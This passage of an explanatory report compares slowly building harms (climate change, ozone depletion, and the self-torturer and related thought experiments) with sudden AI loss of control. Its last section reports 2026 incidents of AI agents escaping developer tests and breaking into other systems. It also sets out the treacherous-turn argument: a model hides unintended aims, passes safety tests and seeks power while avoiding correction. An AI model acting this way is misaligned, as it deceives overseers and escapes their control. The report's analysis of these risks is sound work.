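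The formula for time for adaptation shows how little the early warnings helped. Take the goal of keeping warming below 1.5°C, which the world will probably miss around 2030. An American scientific panel led by Jule Charney gave a usable warning in 1979. Governments adopted the goal 36 years later, in Paris, and many of them plan to reach net zero by 2050, another 35 years on. Then

A = (2030 − 1979) − (36 + 35) = −20 years

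If we count the IPCC's 1995 finding as the first usable warning instead, the warning time and the time governments took to decide are both sixteen years shorter, so A is still −20. An earlier warning would have helped only if governments had also decided earlier.

### What people can undo, and how fast

People can undo some parts of climate change within years and others only over thousands of years, if at all. Emissions are the easiest to reverse. They fell by about 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and rose again almost as quickly.

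Temperature is much harder to lower. Once net emissions reach zero, it would stay roughly level for centuries. The ocean would take up heat ever more slowly, which would warm the surface, but the ocean and land would also keep absorbing CO2 from the air, which would roughly offset that warming. To cool the Earth by 0.1°C, people would have to remove about 0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes of CO2. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) estimates that newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove about 1.3 million tonnes a year. At that rate, this would take about 170,000 years. Forests that people have planted or restored remove about 2 billion tonnes a year. At that rate it would take about 110 years, provided the forests were not cut down or burned. Even at $100 a tonne, several times less than removal by machine costs today, removing 220 billion tonnes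 would cost $22 trillion.

Sea level would keep rising after the temperature stopped rising, because heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean and ice melts slowly. The IPCC expects a rise of 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2°C. Coastal cities may therefore flood long after the people who caused the emissions have died, even if later generations emit nothing.

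Blocking some sunlight would lower the temperature faster, though the CO2 would remain. One method, injecting particles into the stratosphere, could also deepen the ozone hole over Antarctica and delay its recovery, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which an international panel of scientists prepared with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP.

### Tipping points and temporary overshoot

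A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a system keeps changing towards a different state without further pressure. The Greenland ice sheet probably has one. The ice is up to three kilometres thick and the air is colder at the top, so as the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Beyond some temperature, the ice would keep shrinking even if the climate stopped warming. If it all melted, the sea would rise by about 7 metres.

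*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for sixteen parts of the climate system that could tip. It put the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet at 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0°C. Warming has already passed the bottom of that range, so nobody can say with confidence whether the ice sheet has tipped. The review estimated that its collapse would take between 1,000 and 15,000 years.

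Warm-water coral reefs react far more quickly. When the water is too hot, corals expel the algae that feed them and may starve, and seaweed can then cover the dead reef and stop new corals from settling. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also put the threshold for reefs at 1.5°C. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, lowered it to 1.2°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. Warming had reached about 1.4°C, so the report concluded that reefs were already passing their tipping point. Some coral scientists disagree. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepts that reefs are declining but thinks some corals may adapt and some reefs could survive 2°C.

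*The Greater Danger* (2015), a contributor's post on HuffPost, illustrates such uncertain thresholds by comparing the Cuban missile crisis to a precipice whose edge both sides could see, and climate change to a waterfall in Virginia. The waterfall flows over a rounded dome of rock, and people have died there because the slope steepens gradually and nothing marks the point where they can no longer climb back.

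For a slow system such as an ice sheet, passing the threshold may not make large losses inevitable. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow et al., 2023) used two computer models to simulate warming past the threshold, followed by cooling at different speeds. The threshold in these simulations was between 1.7 and 2.3°C. The ice sheet avoided most of the loss even after warming peaked at 6°C or more, as long as warming fell back below 1.5°C within a few centuries. But sea level could still rise by up to several metres in the meantime.

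The result gives people more time to save Greenland's ice sheet, but only if they can cool the planet. Lowering warming from 2.0 to 1.4°C would mean removing about 1,300 billion tonnes of CO2 (0.6 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000), or 33 years of current emissions. Even a temporary overshoot could destroy reefs, because corals can die in a single hot summer.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

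The value of keeping options open can favor either cutting emissions early or waiting, because governments cannot easily remove CO2 already in the air or recover the money they spend on cutting emissions. The economist Charles Kolstad compared these two irreversibilities in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996).

Kolstad argued that excess CO2 is usually a smaller problem than it looks, because a country that has emitted too much can make up for it by emitting less later. Suppose the world plans to emit another 800 billion tonnes and then learns that the safe total is 200 billion tonnes lower. It can still meet the lower total by emitting 600 billion instead. Past emissions become irreversible only when the necessary cut is larger than all planned future emissions. If the world had planned to emit only 150 billion more, it would have to stop at once and also remove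 50 billion tonnes from the air. An investor in an unneeded power plant has no similar way to compensate, so Kolstad gave more weight to money that could not be recovered and favored a slower start to cutting emissions.

The argument was stronger in 1996 than it is now. The remaining budget for 1.5°C has shrunk to about 170 billion tonnes, and if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, the correction needed could easily be larger than that. Money spent on fossil fuels is also hard to recover. Dan Tong and colleagues (2019) calculated that the power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment already in use would emit about 658 billion tonnes over their normal lifetimes. Every new coal plant adds to that figure and gives its owner a reason to oppose closing it early. A government that keeps approving such plants while it waits for better evidence is therefore committing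 money that is hard to recover, too.

An economy can absorb a bad investment but cannot replace an ice sheet, which supports Sunstein's preference for early cuts. If warming turns out to be mild, a country that built too many wind farms will have overspent, but it will still get the electricity. In Fisher and Krutilla's distinction, that is an investor's loss, while the loss of an ice sheet is a loss to everyone. Kolstad's argument is still a good reason to start with measures that are cheap or would be useful anyway, and to be slower to commit to a very expensive project with only one purpose.

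### Is climate change a global catastrophe?

Some researchers doubt that climate change is a global catastrophe in the strict sense. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, cites a chapter by David Frame and Myles Allen that calls it "tough, but endurable". He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who considered an extreme case of 20°C of warming, in which much of the world would at times be too hot for the human body but people could still live on some coasts and high ground. Ord calls this an unparalleled tragedy but finds it hard to see how heat could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war.

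Baum objects to the definition behind this view. Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of all futures open to it, so on Baum's reading an event destroys that potential only if it rules out every good future. On that reading, any uncertainty about whether people would recover counts as evidence that the event is not existential. Baum argues that a risk should instead count as catastrophic until researchers can show that it will not pass the threshold.

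His reasoning depends on how uncertainty spreads out the possible outcomes. Suppose experts expect two hazards to do 50 units of harm each, 100 units would be a global catastrophe, and the possible outcomes of each hazard follow a bell curve. Experts know much more about the first hazard, so its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is only 20, and its chance of passing 100 is 0.6 percent. The second has a standard deviation of 40, and its chance is about 11 percent. The poorly understood hazard is about seventeen times as likely to become a catastrophe, even though the average harm is the same.

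Baum supports this by comparing climate change to nuclear winter. He argues that the extreme forms of both offer a clear and credible way for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Simon Beard and colleagues had written in 2021 that nuclear winter does and climate change does not. Severe cold would stop crops from growing, and severe heat would exceed what the body can tolerate. People could in principle survive the cold with heated buildings and stored food, and the heat with air conditioning.

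The moderate forms of both risks are harder to assess. A war between India and Pakistan, or a few degrees of warming, might cause a global catastrophe only through a long chain of events, such as poor harvests that lead to epidemics or fighting. Much of the uncertainty about climate change concerns these chains, and Baum notes that climate research has paid too little attention to the warmer scenarios, given their likelihood. He concludes that climate change and nuclear winter equally deserve to be called catastrophic risks, though one may be much larger than the other.

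The argument is convincing as a warning against treating ignorance as reassurance, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, and it would apply to almost any poorly understood hazard. In an excerpt from their book *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) estimated a 10 percent chance that warming would eventually exceed 6°C, which they considered an undeniable planetary catastrophe. That estimate is now out of date, because projected emissions have fallen and the IPCC has narrowed its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to CO2. Willis and colleagues reported less than a 1 percent chance of more than 4°C of warming this century, although warming would not necessarily stop in 2100.

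Baum points out that nuclear winter would begin abruptly and conditions would return to normal fairly soon, while warming comes on slowly and can last for centuries. The slow start may help people adapt or may weaken their motivation to do so, and he leaves open which effect is stronger. Climate change is a catastrophic risk under this report's definition because it could seriously harm civilization worldwide, but there is much less evidence that it is an existential risk.

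### How the ozone layer thinned

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of this ozone. Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans since the 1930s because the chemicals were very stable. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that CFCs drift in the lower air for decades without reacting. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom destroys ozone repeatedly.

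One squirt of CFC hairspray did no measurable harm, and neither does one tonne of CO2. But the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the evidence was mainly a theory and some laboratory chemistry.

In 1985 British scientists at Halley, a research station in Antarctica, reported that the ozone above them was disappearing every spring. Chemists had expected gradual thinning around the world, and nobody had predicted such rapid loss there. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. According to NASA, nobody had recorded less than 220 units before 1979. The lowest reading over Antarctica was 194 that year, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. NASA's satellites had also detected the loss, but their software flagged such low values as possible errors, and the agency's scientists were still checking them when the British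 scientists published their findings.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it later became one of the few treaties that every country has ratified. Its first version would only have halved the production of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through it that same month, and their measurements soon pointed clearly to chlorine. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they moved up the deadline for richer countries to 1996.

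The protocol made it routine to tighten controls in this way. Under Article 6, which the 2022 assessment quotes, the parties must review their controls at least every four years based on the latest science and technology. They could therefore start with a weak agreement and strengthen it later, because identified decision-makers would reconsider the controls at each scheduled review.

### A recovery that takes most of a century

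The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer still responds slowly because CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, lasts more than a hundred years in the air. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

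The 2022 assessment expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around these dates:

| Region | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Most of the world (60°N to 60°S) | 2040 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Antarctic | 2066 |

Only the executive summary of its successor, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published so far, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report carried by The Pulse of NH, put the hole's recovery in the 2070s.

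Weather makes the recovery hard to see from one year to the next, so someone who looked only at 2025 and 2026 would think the treaty was failing. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine as in 2000.

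The recovery could also slow down. The treaty still allows unrestricted use of CFCs and similar chemicals as raw materials for making other products (Reimann and colleagues, 2026). Regulators had assumed that about 0.5 percent of the material escapes into the air. Reimann and colleagues estimate that typically 3.6 percent escapes, and calculate that these leaks could delay recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

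Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing, and found in 2009 that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The 2022 assessment estimates that the controls will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century, compared with an extreme case of uncontrolled growth.

### Why CFCs were easier to govern than CO2

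The natural decision point for ozone depletion lay with the producers of CFCs rather than with consumers. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and Du Pont alone made about a quarter. Governments could regulate a few factories instead of billions of spray cans and refrigerators. By contrast, coal, oil and gas come from thousands of companies and still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so limiting them affects almost everything people make or do.

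The costs and benefits also differed. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares official and academic estimates made when the United States was deciding what to do. The country expected to gain about $1.4 trillion from restricting CFCs, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. One prominent estimate for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, put US benefits at $12 billion and costs at $325 billion. Many economists now put the damage from warming much higher, but the contrast helps explain why the United States led on ozone and never ratified Kyoto.

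Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits much of the progress in phasing out CFCs to expert panels on which engineers from the affected industries worked out how to do without the chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons, one group of substitutes, do little harm to ozone but warm the climate, so in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce them as well. The 2022 assessment projects that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

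The treaty also gave countries reasons to join and stay. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, gave poorer countries more time to comply, and set up a fund to help them. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund to cover 2027 to 2029. Climate funds support the Paris Agreement, but it has no trade penalties, although the European Union began charging in 2026 for the carbon emitted in making some imports.

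Finally, scientists can catch cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the air contained more CFC-11 than it would have if countries had stopped making it. Other researchers traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. This monitoring may become weaker. The 2022 assessment warned that several satellites that monitor the stratosphere would soon stop operating without replacements and that large regions lack ground stations. In Kigali, the parties discussed new stations but could not agree on a decision.

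CO2 meets some of these conditions better than others. It is easy to measure, and scientific assessments of climate change and countries' pledges every five years resemble the protocol's reviews. Substitutes are now cheap for electricity and increasingly for cars, though not for cement, steel or long flights. The biggest remaining difference is that many more people and companies would have to change, and many of them stand to lose more.

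### Both harms on the four criteria

In 1974, ozone depletion and climate change looked much alike, since the case for each rested on predictions about invisible gases. Governments have since done more to control ozone depletion, largely because they could regulate the small group of companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas carbon dioxide has no such small group of producers.

| Criterion | Climate change | Ozone depletion |
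|---|---|---|
| Decision points | None by nature; budgets, net-zero dates and five-yearly pledges create weak ones | A few producers, and treaty reviews at least every four years |
| Visibility | Good for CO2, temperature and their cause; poor for tipping points and chains of social effects | Poor until 1985, then good; gaps in monitoring may widen |
| Time for adaptation | Decades of warning, mostly used up by slow decisions; already too little for 1.5°C and perhaps for many reefs | Short after 1985, but enough because governments acted within two years |
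| Reversibility | Emissions within years; temperature only with vast removals; sea level and ice sheets over centuries or millennia, if at all | High but slow, with recovery expected between about 2040 and the 2060s or 2070s |

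## Harms too small to notice: the self-torturer and related thought experiments

A driver who emits a tonne of CO2 can say that the climate would be much the same without it, and so can every other driver. Philosophers have studied this excuse since at least the 1970s, mostly through imaginary cases that leave out the uncertainties of real science. *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky 2016) examines cases where people bring about a result if enough of them act in a certain way, although no single act seems to make a difference. If no act makes a difference, it is hard to say who should have decided differently.

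### The bandits and the harmless torturers

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover described one of the first such cases in 1975. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred men are about to eat, and each bandit takes one man's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty about doing it again. Then they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's explanation that the pleasure of one bean is "below the discrimination threshold", or too small for anyone to notice. The villagers go as hungry as the week before, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from anybody.

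Glover thought that each bandit did a fraction of the harm rather than none, a view he called the Principle of Divisibility, according to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). If losing 100 beans ruins a lunch, taking one bean does a hundredth of that harm. Each bandit does this to 100 people, so he is responsible for one ruined lunch (100 × 1/100 = 1), just as he was the week before.

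Dividing the total gives the wrong answer in some other cases. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth rescuer seems right to join in rather than save one other person who would otherwise die. But if she saved that person instead, 26 people would live rather than 25.

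Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a more disturbing version of the bandits' excuse. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but the victim ends up in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but every torturer can now say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

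Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. He tested this claim with a case in which only one torturer comes to work one morning, and the victims happen to be in severe pain already from natural causes. The torturer turns each switch once. His act has the same effect as one torturer's act on an ordinary day, but it is no longer one of a set of acts that together cause harm. Anyone who thinks he still acts wrongly needs another explanation, such as that pain can get worse without the victim noticing.

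Kagan doubts, for a different reason, that we should judge people by what their group does. A member may be able to do more good on her own than by doing her part, and it is unclear which duty should then come first. He looks instead for an explanation based on what each person's act might change.

### Kagan's triggers

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts by their results. Consequentialists seem unable to object to an act that changes nothing. He replies that many apparently harmless acts have a small chance of doing great harm.

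Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 leads to the deaths of 25 more chickens. For a shopper who doesn't know how many others have bought a chicken, the expected number of extra deaths is

1/25 × 25 = 1

If the butcher orders a crate of T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order of T chickens, so the expected number ordered per purchase is 1/T × T = 1, whatever the size of the crate.

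Kagan then corrects a simplification. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. Even the 50th buyer made no difference, since the next buyer would have taken her place. If 150 people buy chickens, each of them made a difference, because 149 sales would have led to five crates instead of six. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to such a group, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

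The argument depends on her not knowing how many other people will buy chickens that day. If she knew that exactly 66 others would, her purchase would do no expected harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist could then object to it only if it influenced other people.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this defence fails. Real supply chains have slack, so one purchase may be much less likely to affect production than the simple arithmetic implies. For instance, a shop might change its order only when weekly sales fell below 900 or rose above 1,100. If sales were nearly always about 1,000, one purchase would almost never matter. Kagan's supporters can reply that orders must follow sales in the long run, so the few purchases that matter must have a correspondingly large effect. That is true on average, but the average is a poor guide for a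 shopper who knows that sales are nowhere near either limit.

### Whether a difference can be too small to feel

The appeal to triggers does not obviously work in torture cases. Kagan adapts Parfit's case to one victim and a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. If pain is all that matters and no single switch ever makes the pain feel worse, no switch has even a small chance of doing harm.

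Kagan replies that such a machine is impossible. With all the switches off, the victim would say he is not in pain. If no single switch changes how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and would say so. At least one switch must therefore have changed how he felt.

The change from one setting to the next may be slight. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred at one setting and ten times at the setting below. Comparing the two settings directly might never reveal a difference. The victim might notice it only by comparing each with a third, for example if setting 66 felt the same as no current and setting 67 did not.

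Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. Kagan assumes that a person who feels the same must give the same answer when asked whether he is in pain. Nefsky objects that "pain" has no sharp boundary, so a person could reasonably answer yes or no about the same borderline feeling. The self-torturer's answer has to change somewhere between no current and agony, but he need not feel anything different when it does. In later work she argues that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it.

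*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism, holds that either many of the acts must each do a little harm or a few of them must trigger a lot. The expected harm is the same in both cases. If a thousand switches cause 1,000 units of pain, each might add one unit, or ten of them might add 100 units each. Someone who flips one switch without knowing which ten add pain has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 units, so the expected harm is again one unit. Nefsky would deny that all of the harm must come from particular switches.

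Kagan's view seems more plausible for pain, because it is hard to see how someone could go from comfort to agony without ever feeling worse. But even if he is right, the difference between one setting and the next may be impossible to detect in practice. A standard statistical test would need about 15,000 reports at each setting to have a good chance of distinguishing 10 percent from 11 percent, but only about 20 to distinguish 10 percent from 50 percent. Someone monitoring a slow harm should therefore compare the present with a fixed starting point rather than with last week.

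### The self-torturer

The bandits and torturers harm other people, so selfishness might explain what they do. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes one person who receives all the benefits and suffers all the harm. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can try out every setting. He must then return to his previous setting and either stay there or move up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never move down.

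Each step seems rational, but the whole series does not:

1. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings.
2. He would rather have another $10,000 than not.
3. So at every setting below 1,000, he prefers to move up.
4. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain.
5. He would now gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

The self-torturer's preferences form a circle. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Such preferences are irrational under the standard theory of rational choice, though each one looks ordinary. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* cites Quinn's remark that the man's problem is not a lack of willpower. Quinn thought the predicament was common, as Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) notes: "Most of us are like him in one way or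 another."

One reply is that some of the steps must be bad bargains. If he would pay more than $10 million to escape the pain at setting 1,000, then the average step adds pain he would pay more than $10,000 to escape, and he receives only $10,000 for it. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested a way to look for the bad steps. During a trial period, the self-torturer describes each setting many times without knowing which it is. If he called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next 4 percent of the time, that would be evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more.

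Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that this solves the puzzle, because a similar one arises when nobody is unsure about the effects. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes, and the chance that at least one of them causes cancer is

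1 − 0.99999²⁹²'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Every cigarette carries the same risk and gives the same pleasure. On the standard theory, a person with stable preferences should therefore smoke either every cigarette or none, although smoking a few and then stopping seems sensible. A defender of the theory could argue that if the total risk is unacceptable, even the first cigarette was not worth the risk.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think this gets single choices wrong. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he cannot feel. Barry should surely take the money, even if his pain is already at a level where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. A pattern of small steps can therefore be irrational even when each step is reasonable on its own, which they call "top-down irrationality". Writing a book is similar, because no particular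 hour of work is necessary, but an author who always finds something better to do will never finish.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on vague projects, the Self-Torturer, and the sorites*, rejects their conclusion. In the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing all of them does. If the self-torturer's puzzle is only another version of this paradox, it shows a general difficulty with vague boundaries and gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

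Chrisoula Andreou thinks the standard theory overlooks the fact that people sort options into categories such as acceptable and terrible, as well as ranking them in pairs. In her view, the self-torturer would be irrational to end up with a terrible outcome when an acceptable one was available, whatever his preferences between neighbouring settings.

### Stopping at a point chosen in advance

Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. He can choose sensibly because he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. He could try 0, 100, 200 and so on, and decide that 300, with $3 million, is the best of them. Nothing makes 300 special compared with 299 or 301. When he reaches 300, however, he will still prefer 301, and the standard theory gives him no reason to turn down something he prefers. Quinn therefore has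 to hold that an earlier plan can be a reason to act against a present preference.

Michael Bratman argued that the self-torturer should stop where he planned because he would regret going on. If he goes past that point, he can expect to make the same exception at every later setting and end up in agony. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has no reason to expect this. If he planned to stop at setting 25 and stops at 26, he has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. They think he only has to stop somewhere acceptable, which people do all the time, for example when they stop browsing the web early enough to finish a memo.

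White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both approaches inadequate. He would judge the self-torturer's choices by the plan or plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted one. On this view, not having made a plan is no excuse for going too far.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument is persuasive for one person who remembers every step and has good self-control. Their own variation on the puzzle suggests why other cases need a firmer rule. In it, an amnesiac self-torturer forgets each earlier step and expects no further ones. He seems rational each time he accepts the money, even though he ends up in agony. Officials in a post that changes hands every few years can be in much the same position, because each inherits the current setting and considers only the next step up.

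A stopping rule fixed in advance gives these officials a decision point that the harm does not provide. The exact limit is partly arbitrary, as it is with climate targets, but anyone can check whether an official has gone past it. The rule may turn out to be too strict or too loose, so officials can review it at set intervals, comparing present conditions with those at the start. If they reconsider the limit every time somebody wants to take one more step, they are back in the self-torturer's position.

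### Three ways small harms accumulate

In *steady addition*, every step does about the same amount of harm. With a *hidden threshold*, the steps do nothing until one triggers most of the damage. Small steps can also *weaken people's capacity to resist*, so that a shock they could once have absorbed becomes a disaster.

An example of weakened capacity is a hypothetical town whose reservoir holds 100 days of water. Every year the council lets a builder fill in a small part of it, which removes one day's supply. The last two columns of the table show how many days the town would go without water in an ordinary year and in a year with a 60-day drought. The other columns measure harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

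| Steps taken | Steady addition | Hidden threshold at step 70 | Reservoir, ordinary year | Reservoir, 60-day drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Steady addition has no natural decision point because no step matters more than another. Anyone who compares the current state with the starting point can see the harm, though the change from one step to the next may be too small to notice. This harm is also the easiest of the three to reverse. If people can undo the steps at all, undoing half of them removes about half of the harm.

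A hidden threshold makes one step decisive, but people usually learn which one only afterwards, if at all. In Kagan's example, a village lives off a small lake whose fish can replenish until the villagers take one too many. In Glover's similar example, enough extra electric heaters can shut down the whole power supply during a shortage.

A long run of safe steps can be misleading, because the risk of the next step can rise with each safe one. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps, the first step has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing it. After 50 safe steps, the threshold must be among the remaining 50, so the chance for the next step is 1 in 50. After 90 safe steps, it is 1 in 10. If there may be no threshold, the safe steps are also some evidence that there is none, so people have to weigh both possibilities. Turning back is easy until the threshold is crossed, after which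 it may be impossible.

Weakened capacity is the hardest of the three to see, because nothing goes wrong until a shock arrives, and people may then blame the shock. In the reservoir example, the townspeople would probably blame the drought, even though the shortage was caused by building permits that nobody thought of as decisions about drought. Officials could detect the danger beforehand if they measured how much water the town could store, or asked every year how it would cope with 60 dry days. They could restore the reservoir in an ordinary year but not during a drought.

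### Why reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result

Kagan's village, with invented numbers, is an example of how this can happen. The lake holds 1,000 fish, and the population recovers each year as long as 400 are left. Thirty villagers take 20 fish each, which leaves 400. One year each villager takes one more, which leaves 370, and the population starts to die out. Each villager could have put the extra fish back alive that afternoon, but if only one had done so, there would have been 371 fish, which is still too few. All thirty had to put their extra fish back before the other fish died.

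Undoing many steps can also take too long. Suppose people take one step a week but can undo only one step a month. After 40 weeks, they discover that the damage will become permanent in 36 months. They could undo any single step in time, but undoing all 40 would take 40 months. Even if they started immediately, their time for adaptation would be 36 − 40 = −4 months.

Later steps may also depend on earlier ones. The council could cheaply dig out the first filled-in corner of the reservoir while the land was empty. Once families lived there, it would have to buy and demolish their houses, and those families would need water too.

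People may have no reason to start undoing a series of steps, even when each one stays cheap and easy to undo. Quinn's rules could be changed to let the self-torturer move down one setting each week by paying back $10,000. Moving from setting 1,000 to 999 would then cost him $10,000, and he would feel no relief. If he judges each move separately, he will refuse it for the same reason he accepted every move up, and he will stay in agony even though he could turn the dial down. He would pay to go down several hundred settings at once, because he could feel that difference.

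## Sudden loss of control over AI: the incidents and pauses of 2026

A sudden AI catastrophe would happen in one short episode, unlike harm that builds up like the self-torturer's pain, where no step matters much more than the others. An AI system, or many copies of one, would take control of things people depend on, and nobody would be able to stop it. Until recently, the case for worrying about this was almost entirely theoretical. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped from their developers' tests and broke into other organizations' systems. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but they are evidence of how quickly developers notice a loss of control and what they do next.

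### Why the harm might stay hidden

Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI models by rewarding good results. They cannot write aims directly into a model or reliably read them afterwards, so a model may end up with aims that nobody intended.
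2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve after a shutdown. A capable model with unintended aims would therefore have a reason to gain power and avoid correction.
3. A model that understands its situation can work out that its developers would retrain it if they knew its aims. While it is weak, it behaves well.
4. Once it is strong enough to expect to win, it no longer has a reason to behave well.

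Bostrom called the change at the last step the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers would have to get the first truly dangerous system right, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

If the argument is correct, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has dangerous aims. Suppose also that safe models always pass the safety tests. If the tests catch half of the dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5 percent. If dangerous models recognize the tests and 95 percent of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.9), or about 9.5 percent.

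Sudden loss of control is worst on visibility, and therefore on the time left to respond. If the first usable sign is the takeover itself, there is no warning, and A = 0 − (time to decide + time to act), which is negative however fast people respond. The takeover is also assumed to be irreversible. Decision points remain, because people still have to train and run the model, but the developers cannot tell which decision will be fatal.

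Critics object that control could be lost suddenly only if a model became good at hiding before it first tried to gain power. They expect clumsy attempts to come first and warn developers. The usual reply is that correcting these attempts may only teach later models to hide better. Some people at the companies take the danger seriously. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. His estimate is a personal judgement that nobody has a way to check.

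### The attack on Hugging Face

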